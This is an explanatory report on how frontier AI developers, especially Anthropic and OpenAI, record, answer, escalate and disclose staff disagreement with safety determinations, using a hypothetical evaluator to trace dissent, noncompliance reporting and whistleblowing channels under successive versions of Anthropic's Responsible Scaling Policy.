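# How Frontier AI Developers Handle Staff Disagreement in Safety Decisions

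## How a safety decision is made and where staff can disagree

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. These frameworks usually address the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out damaging cyberattacks, or speed up AI research so much that other dangers arrive before anyone is prepared. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI. The first frameworks were voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now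 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which METR found in nine of the twelve. A threshold describes something a model could do that would call for stronger protections. A determination is a company's formal judgment that a model does or does not cross a threshold, that its safeguards are adequate, or that it may go into use. Test scores inform a determination but often do not settle it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to meet Californian and European law, says that a threshold finding also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling the threshold out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".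 Because determinations depend partly on judgment, competent people on the same staff will sometimes disagree.

### One determination, from test to publication

In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a new model. The company's framework requires extra safeguards before release if the model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. This threshold is close to one that OpenAI uses. Ruth is one of the evaluators who test the model.

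Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), a safety decision begins with automated tests for which the company has set a warning score in advance. Evaluators aim to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. Ruth's company has set its warning score at 70 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the model gets 64. Ruth notices that the model often ran out of time before it finished. She reruns forty of the questions with more time and a better search tool, and the model's correct answers rise from 25 to 31. Ruth and her team lead can now reasonably disagree about whether the model crosses the threshold. She thinks it does, while her team lead replies that forty questions are few and that no novice would have such a setup.

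Next, experts draft an assessment. At Anthropic, internal specialists write a periodic risk report that describes the catastrophic risks from the company's models and its reasons for going ahead. At OpenAI, staff compile the test results, and any observations that affect how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report. In Ruth's company, the drafters write that the model does not cross the threshold and mention her rerun in one line, as a preliminary result.

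Reviewers then comment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of July 8, calls for internal feedback on the draft risk report, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. At OpenAI, a staff panel called the Safety Advisory Group reads the Capabilities Report. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may mean specialists trying to get dangerous help from the model or a study in a real laboratory. Ruth submits a two-page comment asking for a deep dive.

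An executive makes the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides or names someone else to do so. Ruth's chief executive reads the draft, looks over the comments and accepts the finding that the model stays below the threshold.

The board's role varies by company. At OpenAI, a board committee can see the process and review decisions. Anthropic informs its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, after executives have approved a risk report. It needs approval from both when its case for proceeding relies heavily on risks that other developers' models already pose.

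The last step is a public document, usually a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety findings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a recent example. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, separately from its model releases. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, in a series of numbered claims with odds stated in words, such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". A specialist could accept the evidence for one of those claims and still disagree with the odds.

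The whole sequence can move fast. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the higher of its two levels. Two weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet it. The system card is dated September 3, so an employee who objected to the finding on the day of the first announcement would have had sixteen days to change what the card reported.

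### Capability, safeguards, deployment

Ruth disagrees about capability, the first of three points at which staff can dispute a determination. Her technical dispute about time budgets matters because the safeguards required depend on whether the model reaches the capability threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, if the automated test results stay below their warning scores, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. If that conclusion is wrong, it can mean that nobody asks the later questions.

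The outcome also depends on who carries the burden of proof. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. Under that rule, Ruth's forty questions might be enough, since she would only have to raise a serious doubt. She would probably lose if her company required positive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. She and her team lead may agree on every number and disagree only about what to do when the numbers are inconclusive.

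Some thresholds involve forecasts as well as measurements. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that AI itself plausibly drives. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company gave its view that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two findings are compatible. An employee could accept the second and dispute the first, which rests on a forecast, without questioning any test.

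Suppose Ruth wins, and the company treats the threshold as crossed. It adds a filter for dangerous requests and monitoring to catch users who get past it. Staff may then disagree about whether these safeguards suffice, and the person best placed to object is now a colleague of Ruth's who has spent three weeks attacking the filter. He found two ways around it, which the company closed, and he expects there is a third. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would weigh the model's capability, how harm could occur, the measured strength of the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already create. It could then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release.

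People who agree on a model's capabilities and safeguards can still disagree about whether to deploy it, because some risk remains after any safeguard and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Anthropic commits to explaining in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. Nobody can answer that question from a test score, and an engineer is not obviously better or worse placed to answer it than a chief executive. Staff may also object that a decision is too cautious. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. An employee could disagree with that decision because they thought the pause was needless or because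 they had wanted it months earlier.

### Dissent, noncompliance reports and whistleblowing

Ruth's objection is dissent because she disagrees with a determination on its merits. She thinks her colleagues made an honest mistake, and she does not claim that anyone broke a rule or acted in bad faith.

Ruth's complaint would fall into a different category if one fact changed. Suppose the framework requires tests on a version of the model that does not refuse, and Ruth discovers that the team tested only the ordinary version, which declined a third of the questions. Raising this would be a noncompliance report, a claim that the company broke its own framework. An investigator can check that claim against the framework's text and the test logs. Or suppose the company announces that no test gave any sign of dangerous capability, and Ruth believes that this misleads the public about a real danger.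 Taking that concern to a protected channel, whether inside the company or at a government authority, would be whistleblowing. One set of facts may support all of these categories, but each requires a different response from the person who receives the complaint.

A channel that works for one kind of objection may therefore not work for another. Anthropic has a process through which staff can report "potential noncompliance with this policy", anonymously if they wish, and it promises to investigate promptly and protect people who report from retaliation. Suppose Ruth sends her original objection through a similar process. The investigator has to ask which commitment the company broke. Experts drafted the assessment, colleagues commented on it, and the executives authorized by the policy made the decision. The investigator could properly close the case as unsubstantiated without anyone looking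 again at the forty questions. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for employees to make informal inquiries, but these too concern potential violations.

OpenAI's wording is broader. Any employee can raise concerns about violations of the framework "or about its implementation", but the promise to track and investigate covers only potential noncompliance. Whether a case like Ruth's would be heard on its merits probably depends on how the people who run the channel interpret "implementation".

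Conversely, a comment to the drafters is a sensible way to dissent but a poor way to report a breach, because the drafters may have committed the breach and will know who wrote the comment. Whistleblowing is harder still. Ruth would have to allege danger or wrongdoing by colleagues she respects, over a question on which she admits she could be wrong, and many people in her position would say nothing.

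METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It lists "challenges of risk-relevant decisions", anonymous staff surveys, a whistleblower policy and reporting channels as separate measures for a healthy risk culture. The entry on challenges is a single line and gives no procedure for making or answering one. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and NASA both have formal, written processes through which staff can register disagreement with a technical or safety decision and have it considered.

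### Recorded, answered, escalated, disclosed

Companies' arrangements for handling disagreement differ mainly in whether someone records a staff objection, whether anyone must answer it, whether it reaches the board, and whether the company discloses it. Published frameworks show only part of this. A company may have practices it never wrote down, so a framework that mentions no way to object does not prove that staff lack one.

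A written record shows what Ruth argued and when. If the model later turns out to help novices, a dated note lets the company find out whether it had a warning and why the warning failed. Without the note, her objection is preserved only in other people's memories of a meeting. OpenAI commits to documenting the relevant reports to its Safety Advisory Group and the group's decision and reasoning, but a file could contain all of that and still omit Ruth's two pages. However, people write more guardedly when they expect a lawyer or a journalist to read the result, and they leave out some doubts they would mention over lunch.

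A decision-maker who must answer an objection has to explain why it fails. Ruth can check a specific reason, such as "No novice would have this setup", but not a reply of "feedback considered". However, answering takes senior people's time in the weeks before a release, when they have the least to spare, and a company that must answer everything may resort to boilerplate. Executives may also fear obstruction. OpenAI specifies that its leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster". But a right to an answer is much weaker than a right to block. A company could require a reply within a few days and still let the executive go ahead.

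Sending the objection to the board puts it before people who did not make the decision. This matters because the executive who accepted the draft is also responsible for the launch date and revenue. But directors have little time, and few could judge an argument about time budgets. They would stop reading if every disagreement reached them, so somebody has to select and summarize the objections. If the drafters do it, Ruth's two pages may be reduced to "some staff suggested further testing". She also takes a personal risk by going over her manager's head, even under a policy that allows it.

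Disclosure matters most to outsiders, who cannot tell a unanimous finding from a contested one if they see only the conclusion. It also carries the most obvious risks. Ruth's note describes the setup that got better performance from the model, and publishing it would give that method to the people the threshold is meant to stop. Anthropic lists public safety, intellectual property, legal duties and personal privacy among its reasons for redacting risk reports, and at least three of these could apply to her note. On a team of six, even an unsigned objection is easy to trace to its author. Drafters who know that dissent will become public may also pressure colleagues to drop it beforehand. A company could reduce these risks by publishing only that an evaluator disputed the capability finding, the rough grounds for the objection, and the executives' reasons for going ahead.

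## How internal criticism reaches Anthropic's executives, board and trust

If Ruth worked at Anthropic, her two pages would most likely enter the formal process as comments on a draft risk report. Section 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), or RSP, governs what happens to such comments. This version took effect on July 8 and appears to be the latest as of early December 2026.

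### From the draft to the board

After Anthropic's specialists draft the report, the company asks for feedback internally and usually from outside experts it trusts, and may revise the draft in response. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then receive the report, the internal feedback and any outside feedback that has arrived. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and settle any development or deployment plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they "promptly" share it, their decision and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

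The last step matters most to a critic on the staff. The executives must forward the feedback whether or not they agree with it, so Ruth would not have to go over her manager's head to reach the directors. A director who reads it can ask why her forty questions did not change the finding. But the directors and trustees are usually reading about a decision the executives have already made, and no clause requires them to discuss the feedback or approve anything. The board could presumably still step in, as boards can with most executive decisions.

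Some disagreements have no clear place in this procedure. The chief executive and the RSO decide together, and the policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. Section 3.4 also applies only to the periodic risk reports. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy requires no feedback step for that analysis. An objection to a release in March might therefore not be heard until a report in May. Anthropic's August risk report has a section on the review before a model's internal deployment, and Ruth might get a hearing there sooner, but the RSP does not require one.

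Version 3.4 may have made commenting a little easier. Earlier reports had to cover every model that was public at the time of publication, so the drafters could have to add a new model in the final days. A report now describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic says this makes thorough reports easier to produce, but it should also mean that reviewers comment on a draft that is no longer changing.

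### When the board and the trust must approve

In one situation the executives cannot decide alone. Ruth might convince the company that its model would help novices. But if two rivals already sell models that would help them just as much, the company could argue that its own release adds little danger. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. If such an argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the risk report.

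A lower bar applies to what the report must contain. When Anthropic judges that the industry's AI systems pose a high level of risk, and its case for proceeding relies even partly on a marginal argument, it has to write about four further matters:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how far that comparison influenced its assessment
- what good comes of continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation

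A marginal argument can therefore be important enough to explain in print without being important enough to need the board's consent. No clause specifies who decides whether that consent is needed. The RSO makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so the decision may well fall to one of the two people whose approval would otherwise be sufficient. An employee's comment that the draft understates how heavily the case relies on competitors would be unusually consequential, because accepting it could give two more bodies a veto.

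Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a close reading of the February version, counts "veto points" for the executives, the board and the LTBT among the commitments that matter most. The board and the LTBT are veto points for risk reports only when marginal risk is a major part of the case. Mowshowitz concludes that "the central principle is trust", because Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time. However, changes need the board's approval, after consultation with the LTBT.

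### What version 2.2 offered

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 until February 2026, usually placed staff feedback after the decision on a model. When a model was notably more capable than the last one to get a full assessment, staff compiled a Capability Report to argue that it was still far enough below the thresholds, and the chief executive and the RSO ruled on it. The feedback that followed was mainly meant to improve the company's methods for next time, though for "high-stakes issues" the executives would "likely" ask for comments first. Version 3.0 was better for critics in this respect because it always put comments before the decision.

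The older text was stronger in other respects. The executives had to share their decision and the feedback with the board and the LTBT "before moving forward", which gave the directors at least some chance to object before a release. Since version 3.0, the executives share both after approving the report, and the policy does not tie the timing to any release.

Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under version 3.4, the threshold for automated AI research counts as met if Anthropic determines that it is, so a doubt like Ruth's probably carries less weight now.

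A footnote in version 2.2 came closer to a channel for dissent than anything in the later versions. Anthropic committed to establishing pathways for staff to raise any issue related to the policy, including "the overall risk levels of our models". Ruth could have used such a pathway without alleging that anyone broke a rule. But the footnote did not say who would receive concerns or require anyone to reply. Versions 3.0 to 3.4 contain no equivalent clause. Anthropic may have kept the pathways in practice, but the only staff reporting channel it still commits to in the RSP is for noncompliance.

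### Separate reviewers become solicited feedback

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, "separate internal reviewers" would provide comprehensive feedback on the report. Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic replaced this with a commitment to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback" and added that it may use the feedback to improve the report. Under both versions, Anthropic seeks the same kinds of criticism and sends it to the same people. Version 3.4 keeps version 3.1's wording.

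The most obvious loss is the word "separate", which was dropped in April. In February the reviewers presumably had to be people other than the drafters. Now a drafting team could satisfy the clause by asking close colleagues, or arguably one another. The duty is also weaker because the company only has to ask for feedback, so a request that drew a few cursory replies would meet the requirement.

On the other hand, the February wording might have excluded Ruth. She ran some of the tests behind the assessment, so a colleague could have argued that she was not separate from it. An open request can reach the people who know the evidence best, although neither version gives any particular employee a right to comment.

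The permission to revise is harder to judge. Suppose the drafters read Ruth's comment and rerun the whole test with more time. The new score is 71, above the warning level of 70, so they rewrite the finding. Because of her objection, the executives get a better report than if the drafters had left a known flaw and attached her note.

But the drafters might instead add one sentence saying that performance rose somewhat with longer time limits, and consider the comment resolved. Ruth, who asked for a fuller study, would still consider it open. If her original two pages still go to the chief executive, little is lost. But if the drafters forward only the comments they consider open, the executives and later the board will see a report with no visible objection to its main finding.

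Read literally, the policy rules out that second outcome, because the internal feedback goes forward with the report and there is no exception for comments the drafters have already acted on. But the policy does not specify whether the feedback is forwarded verbatim or summarized. Comments on an earlier draft are also awkward to read beside a later one, which gives someone a reason to edit them. The April wording probably makes reports more accurate, but it also makes it easier for an objection to drop out of the record without anyone intending to suppress it.

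METR faced a similar problem as an outside reviewer. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers one part of Anthropic's February risk report and takes into account changes that METR expected the company to make. METR also wrote a version of the review for the report as it stood on April 27, and explained the main differences in an appendix. With this method, a company can revise its report without losing the critic's original assessment. The current RSP allows Anthropic to do the same with staff comments but does not require it.

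In the changelog for version 3.1, the April revision, Anthropic lists the use of internal feedback among three changes that it calls "mostly clarificatory in nature". That description is plausible for the permission to revise, because version 3.0 did not forbid drafters to correct mistakes, and it would have been odd to publish an error that a reviewer had already caught. It is less convincing for the deletion of the word "separate", which removed an assurance that the February text had given.

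People who followed the policy only through Anthropic's public update page could have missed the change. The April 2 entry lists "two minor updates": a clearer threshold for automated AI research and a clarification that the company remains free to pause. It describes the other edits only as small changes for style and clarity. The page does offer a marked-up comparison with the previous version, so the company did not conceal the new wording.

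### Who can read the whole report

Staff who took no part in the review can challenge an assessment only if they can read it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic gave summaries to regular-clearance staff, who have ordinary access to company information, and a minimally redacted version to a smaller group. Under version 3.0, it promised all regular-clearance staff the final, unredacted report.

Version 3.4 reversed part of that. Anthropic must now share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explains that some information material to the risk assessment is sensitive enough to need "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grows.

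This is a reasonable concern, since every additional reader makes a leak more likely. But by Anthropic's account, the information withheld from most staff is material to the assessment, so an employee outside the 200 may be unable to tell whether a finding is sound. The policy also leaves open who chooses the 200 and whether that group must include the people who ran the tests.

The change also matters because, since July, fewer people may be able to compare the public and unredacted versions of a risk report. Anthropic must commission an external review when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that an outsider could not tell from it whether they agree with the conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can make that judgment, and the RSP notes that employees who have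 the unredacted report will be in a position to raise concerns about it. This is one of the few places where the policy anticipates staff disagreeing with a judgment, as opposed to reporting a breach.

Access to the final report also does not replace a role in reviewing the draft, since the final text may reach most readers after the executives have decided. Anthropic's commitment covers only the report, not the feedback that colleagues gave, so Ruth might never learn that four other people had raised the same doubt.

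### What the trust can do with a criticism

The LTBT's trustees receive the staff feedback. Since version 3.2, of April 29, 2026, they can get help judging it by requesting an external review of all or part of a risk report, which Anthropic must then carry out. Anthropic now needs the LTBT's approval for its choice of outside reviewers, whereas version 3.0 only required it to consult the LTBT. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses.

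These powers mean that an internal objection could lead to an independent review. A trustee who reads Ruth's comment and finds the executives' decision hard to reconcile with it could ask for a review of the section on biological weapons. The reviewers would need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and could not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They would see the report with only the redactions required by law. Anthropic would ask them to comment within 30 days and to explain any disagreement with the report's key claims.

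The route has several weak points. The LTBT does not have to request a review, and any review it requests can be private. The policy does not require Anthropic to delay a release while the reviewers work. The reviewers receive the risk report but not the staff feedback, so they may never examine the time limits on Ruth's test unless a trustee points them out. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report. For now, reviewers get the report within a week of when the board and the LTBT do.

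Risk reports are valuable for transparency but "still largely rely on self-reporting", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the February version by researchers at GovAI. The LTBT's newer powers reduce that reliance if the trustees use them. The LTBT also has a public outlet in the commentary that closes Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The RSP does not require the trustees to account, there or elsewhere, for the staff criticism they have received.

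More outsiders may soon hear such criticism directly. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have access similar to an employee's. Version 3.4 gives them no part in reviewing risk reports, but a later version may, since Amodei says the company hopes to formalize its recent voluntary steps over time.

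### No duty to reply

Anthropic's procedure provides for escalation better than for the other three things that can happen to an objection. The feedback routinely goes to the executives, the board and the LTBT, without the critic or a sympathetic manager having to push it there.

The provision for keeping a record of feedback is weaker. Forwarding feedback implies that it is written down somewhere, but no clause requires the company to keep it, preserve the original wording or note who wrote it. Anthropic does commit to documenting every noncompliance report and what it found. Ruth could therefore expect a file if she alleged that her team had skipped a test, but her argument that the team had misread a test might survive only as an attachment to an old draft.

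The executives can also approve the report without explaining to the board, or to the person who objected, why an objection failed. The drafters don't have to identify minority views either. If two of the six specialists on the biology section thought the model crossed the threshold, the report could still present the finding as the company's settled opinion, and a director would have to work out the split from the comments.

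Anthropic does not have to include internal feedback in its risk reports. In each report, it must review certain past decisions to deploy models internally and discuss whether they still appear reasonable given new information. If later evidence proved Ruth right about one of those models, the next report might have to acknowledge the evidence, but it would not have to mention that an evaluator had warned of the problem beforehand.

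Anthropic can publish criticism of its own assessments when it chooses to. The table of contents of its August risk report lists a section in which Claude, the company's AI model, reviews the misalignment assessment. The RSP does not require a similar section for staff views.

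## Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its own policy

Anthropic promises more to an employee who reports a breach of the RSP than to one who criticizes a draft risk report. Section 4 of the current RSP requires Anthropic to investigate and document reports of noncompliance and to correct any breach it confirms. A separate document, the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy (the "reporting policy"), sets out the procedure.

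Anthropic's reporting policy has been public for only about a year. In November 2025 the company had no public whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), though it had described its protections for staff in a survey response. It published the first version that December. It released a revised version to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on March 24.

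### A report from start to finish

Suppose the chief executive and the RSO approve the risk report, and Ruth then learns that the drafters never sent them the staff comments, including her two pages. This omission would breach the RSP, and an investigator could confirm it from a few emails.

Under the February policy, Ruth can first raise the matter informally, perhaps to ask whether a missing attachment counts as noncompliance. If she wants an investigation, she has to make a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline. The compliance team triages the report and sends it to an investigator, who will be the RSO unless Ruth names another leader. She probably would, because the RSO approved the risk report without the comments and should have noticed that they were missing.

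If the investigator confirms the breach, Anthropic must take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". Here that might mean sending the comments to the two executives and asking whether they stand by their approval. The board hears about the case in a quarterly update, whether or not the investigator found a breach. Anthropic must notify the board promptly only if a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, and it may then inform the public too. An unsent attachment might not qualify, so the directors could first learn of it almost three months later, when the model might already be on sale.

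The RSP sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, and Anthropic does not promise to delay a release until the investigation ends. The clause also doesn't require anyone to tell Ruth the result.

### What the February revision changed

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns, published the first outside analysis of the December version. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) identifies NAVEX, an outside company, as the hotline's operator and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, as the RSO at the time.

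| | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal channels | One hotline | Email or anonymous hotline |
| Who handles a report | The RSO by default | The compliance team triages it, then the RSO or another leader named by the reporter investigates |
| If the report is about the RSO | It goes to Anthropic's president | It goes to "another senior leader" |
| Informal questions | No provision | Allowed, but they do not count as reports |
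| Updates to the board | "Periodic" | Quarterly, whether or not a report is substantiated |

Under the December wording, the board might have heard about reports only once a year. Quarterly updates that include unsubstantiated reports also let directors see which reports executives dismissed. If four reports in a row are found unsubstantiated, a director can ask who investigated them. California's new law may have left Anthropic little choice about the frequency. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists quarterly reporting to officers and directors among the law's requirements.

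Because the compliance team triages reports, somebody other than the RSO knows each one exists, which makes it harder for one person to ignore it. But the team also decides what kind of complaint it has received. If it classifies Ruth's report as an ordinary disagreement, the report may never reach an investigator. It might not appear in the quarterly update either, because Anthropic promises the board updates on "potential noncompliance", not on everything staff send in.

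The informal route has a similar weakness. It should help people who are unsure whether they have anything to report, and there may be many of them. One respondent to an anonymous survey of AI company staff, quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies*, did not know their employer's whistleblowing procedures well and found it uncomfortable to ask. A short conversation is much easier than a formal accusation and may quickly clear up a misunderstanding.

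However, an informal conversation does not trigger an investigation. Suppose Ruth describes the missing comments to someone who tells her that the executives surely knew what staff thought. She may leave believing that she has reported the problem, while Anthropic has no report to investigate or include in the board's update. A simple remedy would be for the listener to end every such conversation by asking whether the employee wants to make a formal report.

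### The officer who approves and investigates

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer receives and addresses reports of noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer also interprets the policy and approves determinations under it, so a complaint about a determination can reach one of the people who made it.

There are good reasons to involve the RSO, since few people will know the policy as well and the RSO has the authority to fix a problem at once. Many reports would presumably concern something the RSO had no part in, such as a late test or an incomplete log. An investigator from outside the safety teams might take weeks to understand a problem like this that the RSO could understand in an afternoon.

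The conflict is serious when the report is about an approval. If Ruth accuses the drafters of leaving out evidence against their conclusion, and the RSO upholds her complaint, that means the RSO approved a deficient report. An honest person could still struggle to judge that complaint fairly, and Ruth might not believe even a correct answer.

The main protection for a staff member reporting a breach is her ability to choose a leader other than the RSO to receive the report. The current RSP requires Anthropic to offer at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. But that executive presumably still answers to the chief executive, who approves risk reports together with the RSO. The RSP has no separate route for complaints about the chief executive's conduct.

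Anthropic promises in the RSP that when a report concerns the conduct of the RSO, "at least one recipient will be ...". The published reporting policy offers only "another senior leader", who need not be a director, and Anthropic has redacted the names. A later change to the RSP probably did not cause this mismatch, because Anthropic presented the February revision of the reporting policy as aligned with version 3.0 of the RSP, and the RSP's changelog lists no change to this clause since then.

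The two documents may be consistent in practice. The December version named the president as the alternative recipient, and Daniela Amodei, who has held that post, has also sat on the board. If the redacted name is hers, Anthropic is keeping its promise. But she is also the chief executive's sister, so an employee complaining about something the chief executive helped approve might want a different director. Staff can presumably read the names in the internal version. Anthropic could settle the question for everyone else, without revealing a name, by replacing "another senior leader" with "a member of the board".

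It is also unclear when a report "concerns the conduct of the RSO". If Ruth alleges that the drafters omitted a result and the RSO failed to notice, her complaint is mainly about the drafters, so a strict reader could conclude that no director needs to receive it.

### Turning a disagreement into a breach

The reporting policy does not cover Ruth's original objection, that her colleagues had misjudged the model. She might be tempted to recast it as a breach, and the RSP's wording leaves some room for that.

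Anthropic commits in the RSP to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and into sharing what it finds. Ruth could argue that a test on which the model kept running out of time does not meet that standard. One investigator might agree, while another might reply that the team spent weeks on a dozen tests and that Ruth only wants a better version of one of them. The RSO's view of "significant effort" would probably prevail, since the RSO interprets the policy.

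Ruth would have a better case if the drafters had deleted the line about her rerun. A risk report must document the results of capability tests for each model it covers, along with other evidence the company considered, as appropriate. An investigator would have to decide whether forty repeated questions count as a test or as evidence worth including. That is a much narrower question than whether the model is dangerous. If she won, her result would go into the report, but the finding could stay the same.

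Anthropic has treated weak testing as a failure to comply with its policy. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the RSP and listed a few instances in which it had not met "the full letter of its requirements". It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. Ruth's complaint about time limits and search tools resembles the second problem, so in 2024 she could reasonably have argued that it was a compliance matter.

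Breaches of the testing rules would be harder to report now. The first RSP prescribed how often to test and how large a safety margin to allow. Anthropic concluded from the 2024 review that it needed more flexibility, and it has since replaced many specific testing rules with general expectations. That may well produce better tests, because staff no longer have to follow a method they know to be outdated. But employees can only report breaches of actual rules, and as the rules become more general, more disagreements about testing become disagreements about judgment, which the reporting policy does not cover.

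Anthropic could widen the channel to cover disagreements about risk, though an investigation is poorly suited to resolving them. Investigators would struggle to "substantiate" a claim that a risk is 10 percent and not 2 percent, and Ruth's colleagues would have reason to resent an inquiry into an honest estimate. Yet the present arrangement gives her a reason to allege misconduct, since that is how she can get a guaranteed investigation and a mention to the board.

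### Refusing to take part

The reporting policy also protects employees who refuse to do work they believe violates the RSP. They can refuse before any damage is done, whereas an investigation usually comes afterward.

Suppose a manager asks Ruth to prepare the biology section for publication without her rerun. She can decline if she believes that leaving it out would violate the RSP, and Anthropic has promised not to punish her for that. The protection does not seem to apply if she believes only that the section reaches the wrong conclusion. In either case, the manager could give the job to someone else, so her refusal would not stop publication, though it would make the manager explain to another person why she had declined.

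The value of the promise depends partly on whether an employee could enforce it. AIWI warns that internal policies generally create no enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly, and that most US technology companies employ staff at will, meaning either side can end the job at any time. In its December policy, Anthropic said that staff who raise concerns internally about RSP noncompliance are legally protected from retaliation. AIWI noted that this statement could rest on several legal bases and planned to ask which one Anthropic meant.

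### What the channel leaves out

AIWI called the December policy "partial" because it does not cover other misconduct or violations of law, which Anthropic handles under separate policies that it had not published. AIWI found the relationship between the policies confusing and wanted to know how far contractors and research partners could use the channel.

The reporting channel's restriction to the RSP matters more now that Anthropic has a second framework for some of the same risks. Anthropic describes the RSP as its voluntary policy, while its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, is how it complies with California's SB 53 and other regulations. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which are not among the RSP's capability thresholds. An evaluator who discovers that the company skipped a step in a cyberattack assessment may therefore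 have found a breach of the framework with legal force, and the published reporting policy would not clearly apply. Anthropic may well have another channel for such reports, but outsiders cannot see its terms.

Staff whose disagreement involves no breach may be able to raise it through another channel. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a public page about its safety practices, lists three main ways for employees to raise safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, the anonymous channel for RSP violations, and a general forum for sharing concerns and suggesting safety improvements. Ruth could post her two pages in the forum without accusing anybody. The Hub entry mentions confidentiality protections but does not specify who reads the forum or whether anyone has to reply.

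Anthropic does not appear to have answered AIWI's questions in public. Its February revision expanded the channels and added the informal route but kept the scope that AIWI had called partial. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, still told Transformer, in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that he welcomed Anthropic's decision to publish without direct pressure from regulators or a scandal. His praise may be slightly generous, since California had passed SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections, less than three months before Anthropic published. But Anthropic had supported the bill, and several competitors subject to the law had still published nothing.

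AIWI also urges caution about internal channels in general, reporting that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. That figure does not measure how often people who report internally face retaliation, at Anthropic or elsewhere. An employer can hardly retaliate over a complaint it has never heard of, and AIWI also reports that about three-quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally.

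### No public figures on use

Anthropic appears to have published no figures on how many reports it receives, how many it substantiates or what happens to the people who make them. According to AIWI, Anthropic once informally shared some information about use of the channel during a review of its RSP with METR. In the December policy, Anthropic committed to checking compliance through monitoring and internal and external reviews, which AIWI considered a first among frontier AI companies. Anthropic did not specify what it would measure, and it did not promise to publish the results.

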